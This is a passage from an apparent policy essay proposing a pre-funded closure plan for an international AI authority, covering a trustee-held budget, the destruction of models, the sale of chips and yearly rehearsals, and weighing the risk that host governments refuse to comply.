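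The most useful measure would be a plan for closing the authority, agreed and paid for at the beginning. It could take effect once the authority had less than a year's money left. The authority would then stop training new models, keep essential services running while customers moved elsewhere, and hand its inspection records to a named successor. Members would already have agreed which models to destroy and who could buy the chips. If closure took eighteen months at half the authority's normal annual costs of $4 billion, it would need $3 billion. An independent trustee could hold that money where neither the authority nor any single government could spend it.

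Governments may not follow such a plan when the time comes. A country with a valuable model on its territory would face great pressure to keep it, and no other member might be strong enough to object. Plans can also rest on bad assumptions, as the Tin Council's rules for closing its buffer stock did. Yearly rehearsals would expose some of these problems. The members could close one data centre, move its customers and check that nobody had kept a copy of the models. If a host country refused to take part while the authority was still rich, the others would have time to move their chips elsewhere.
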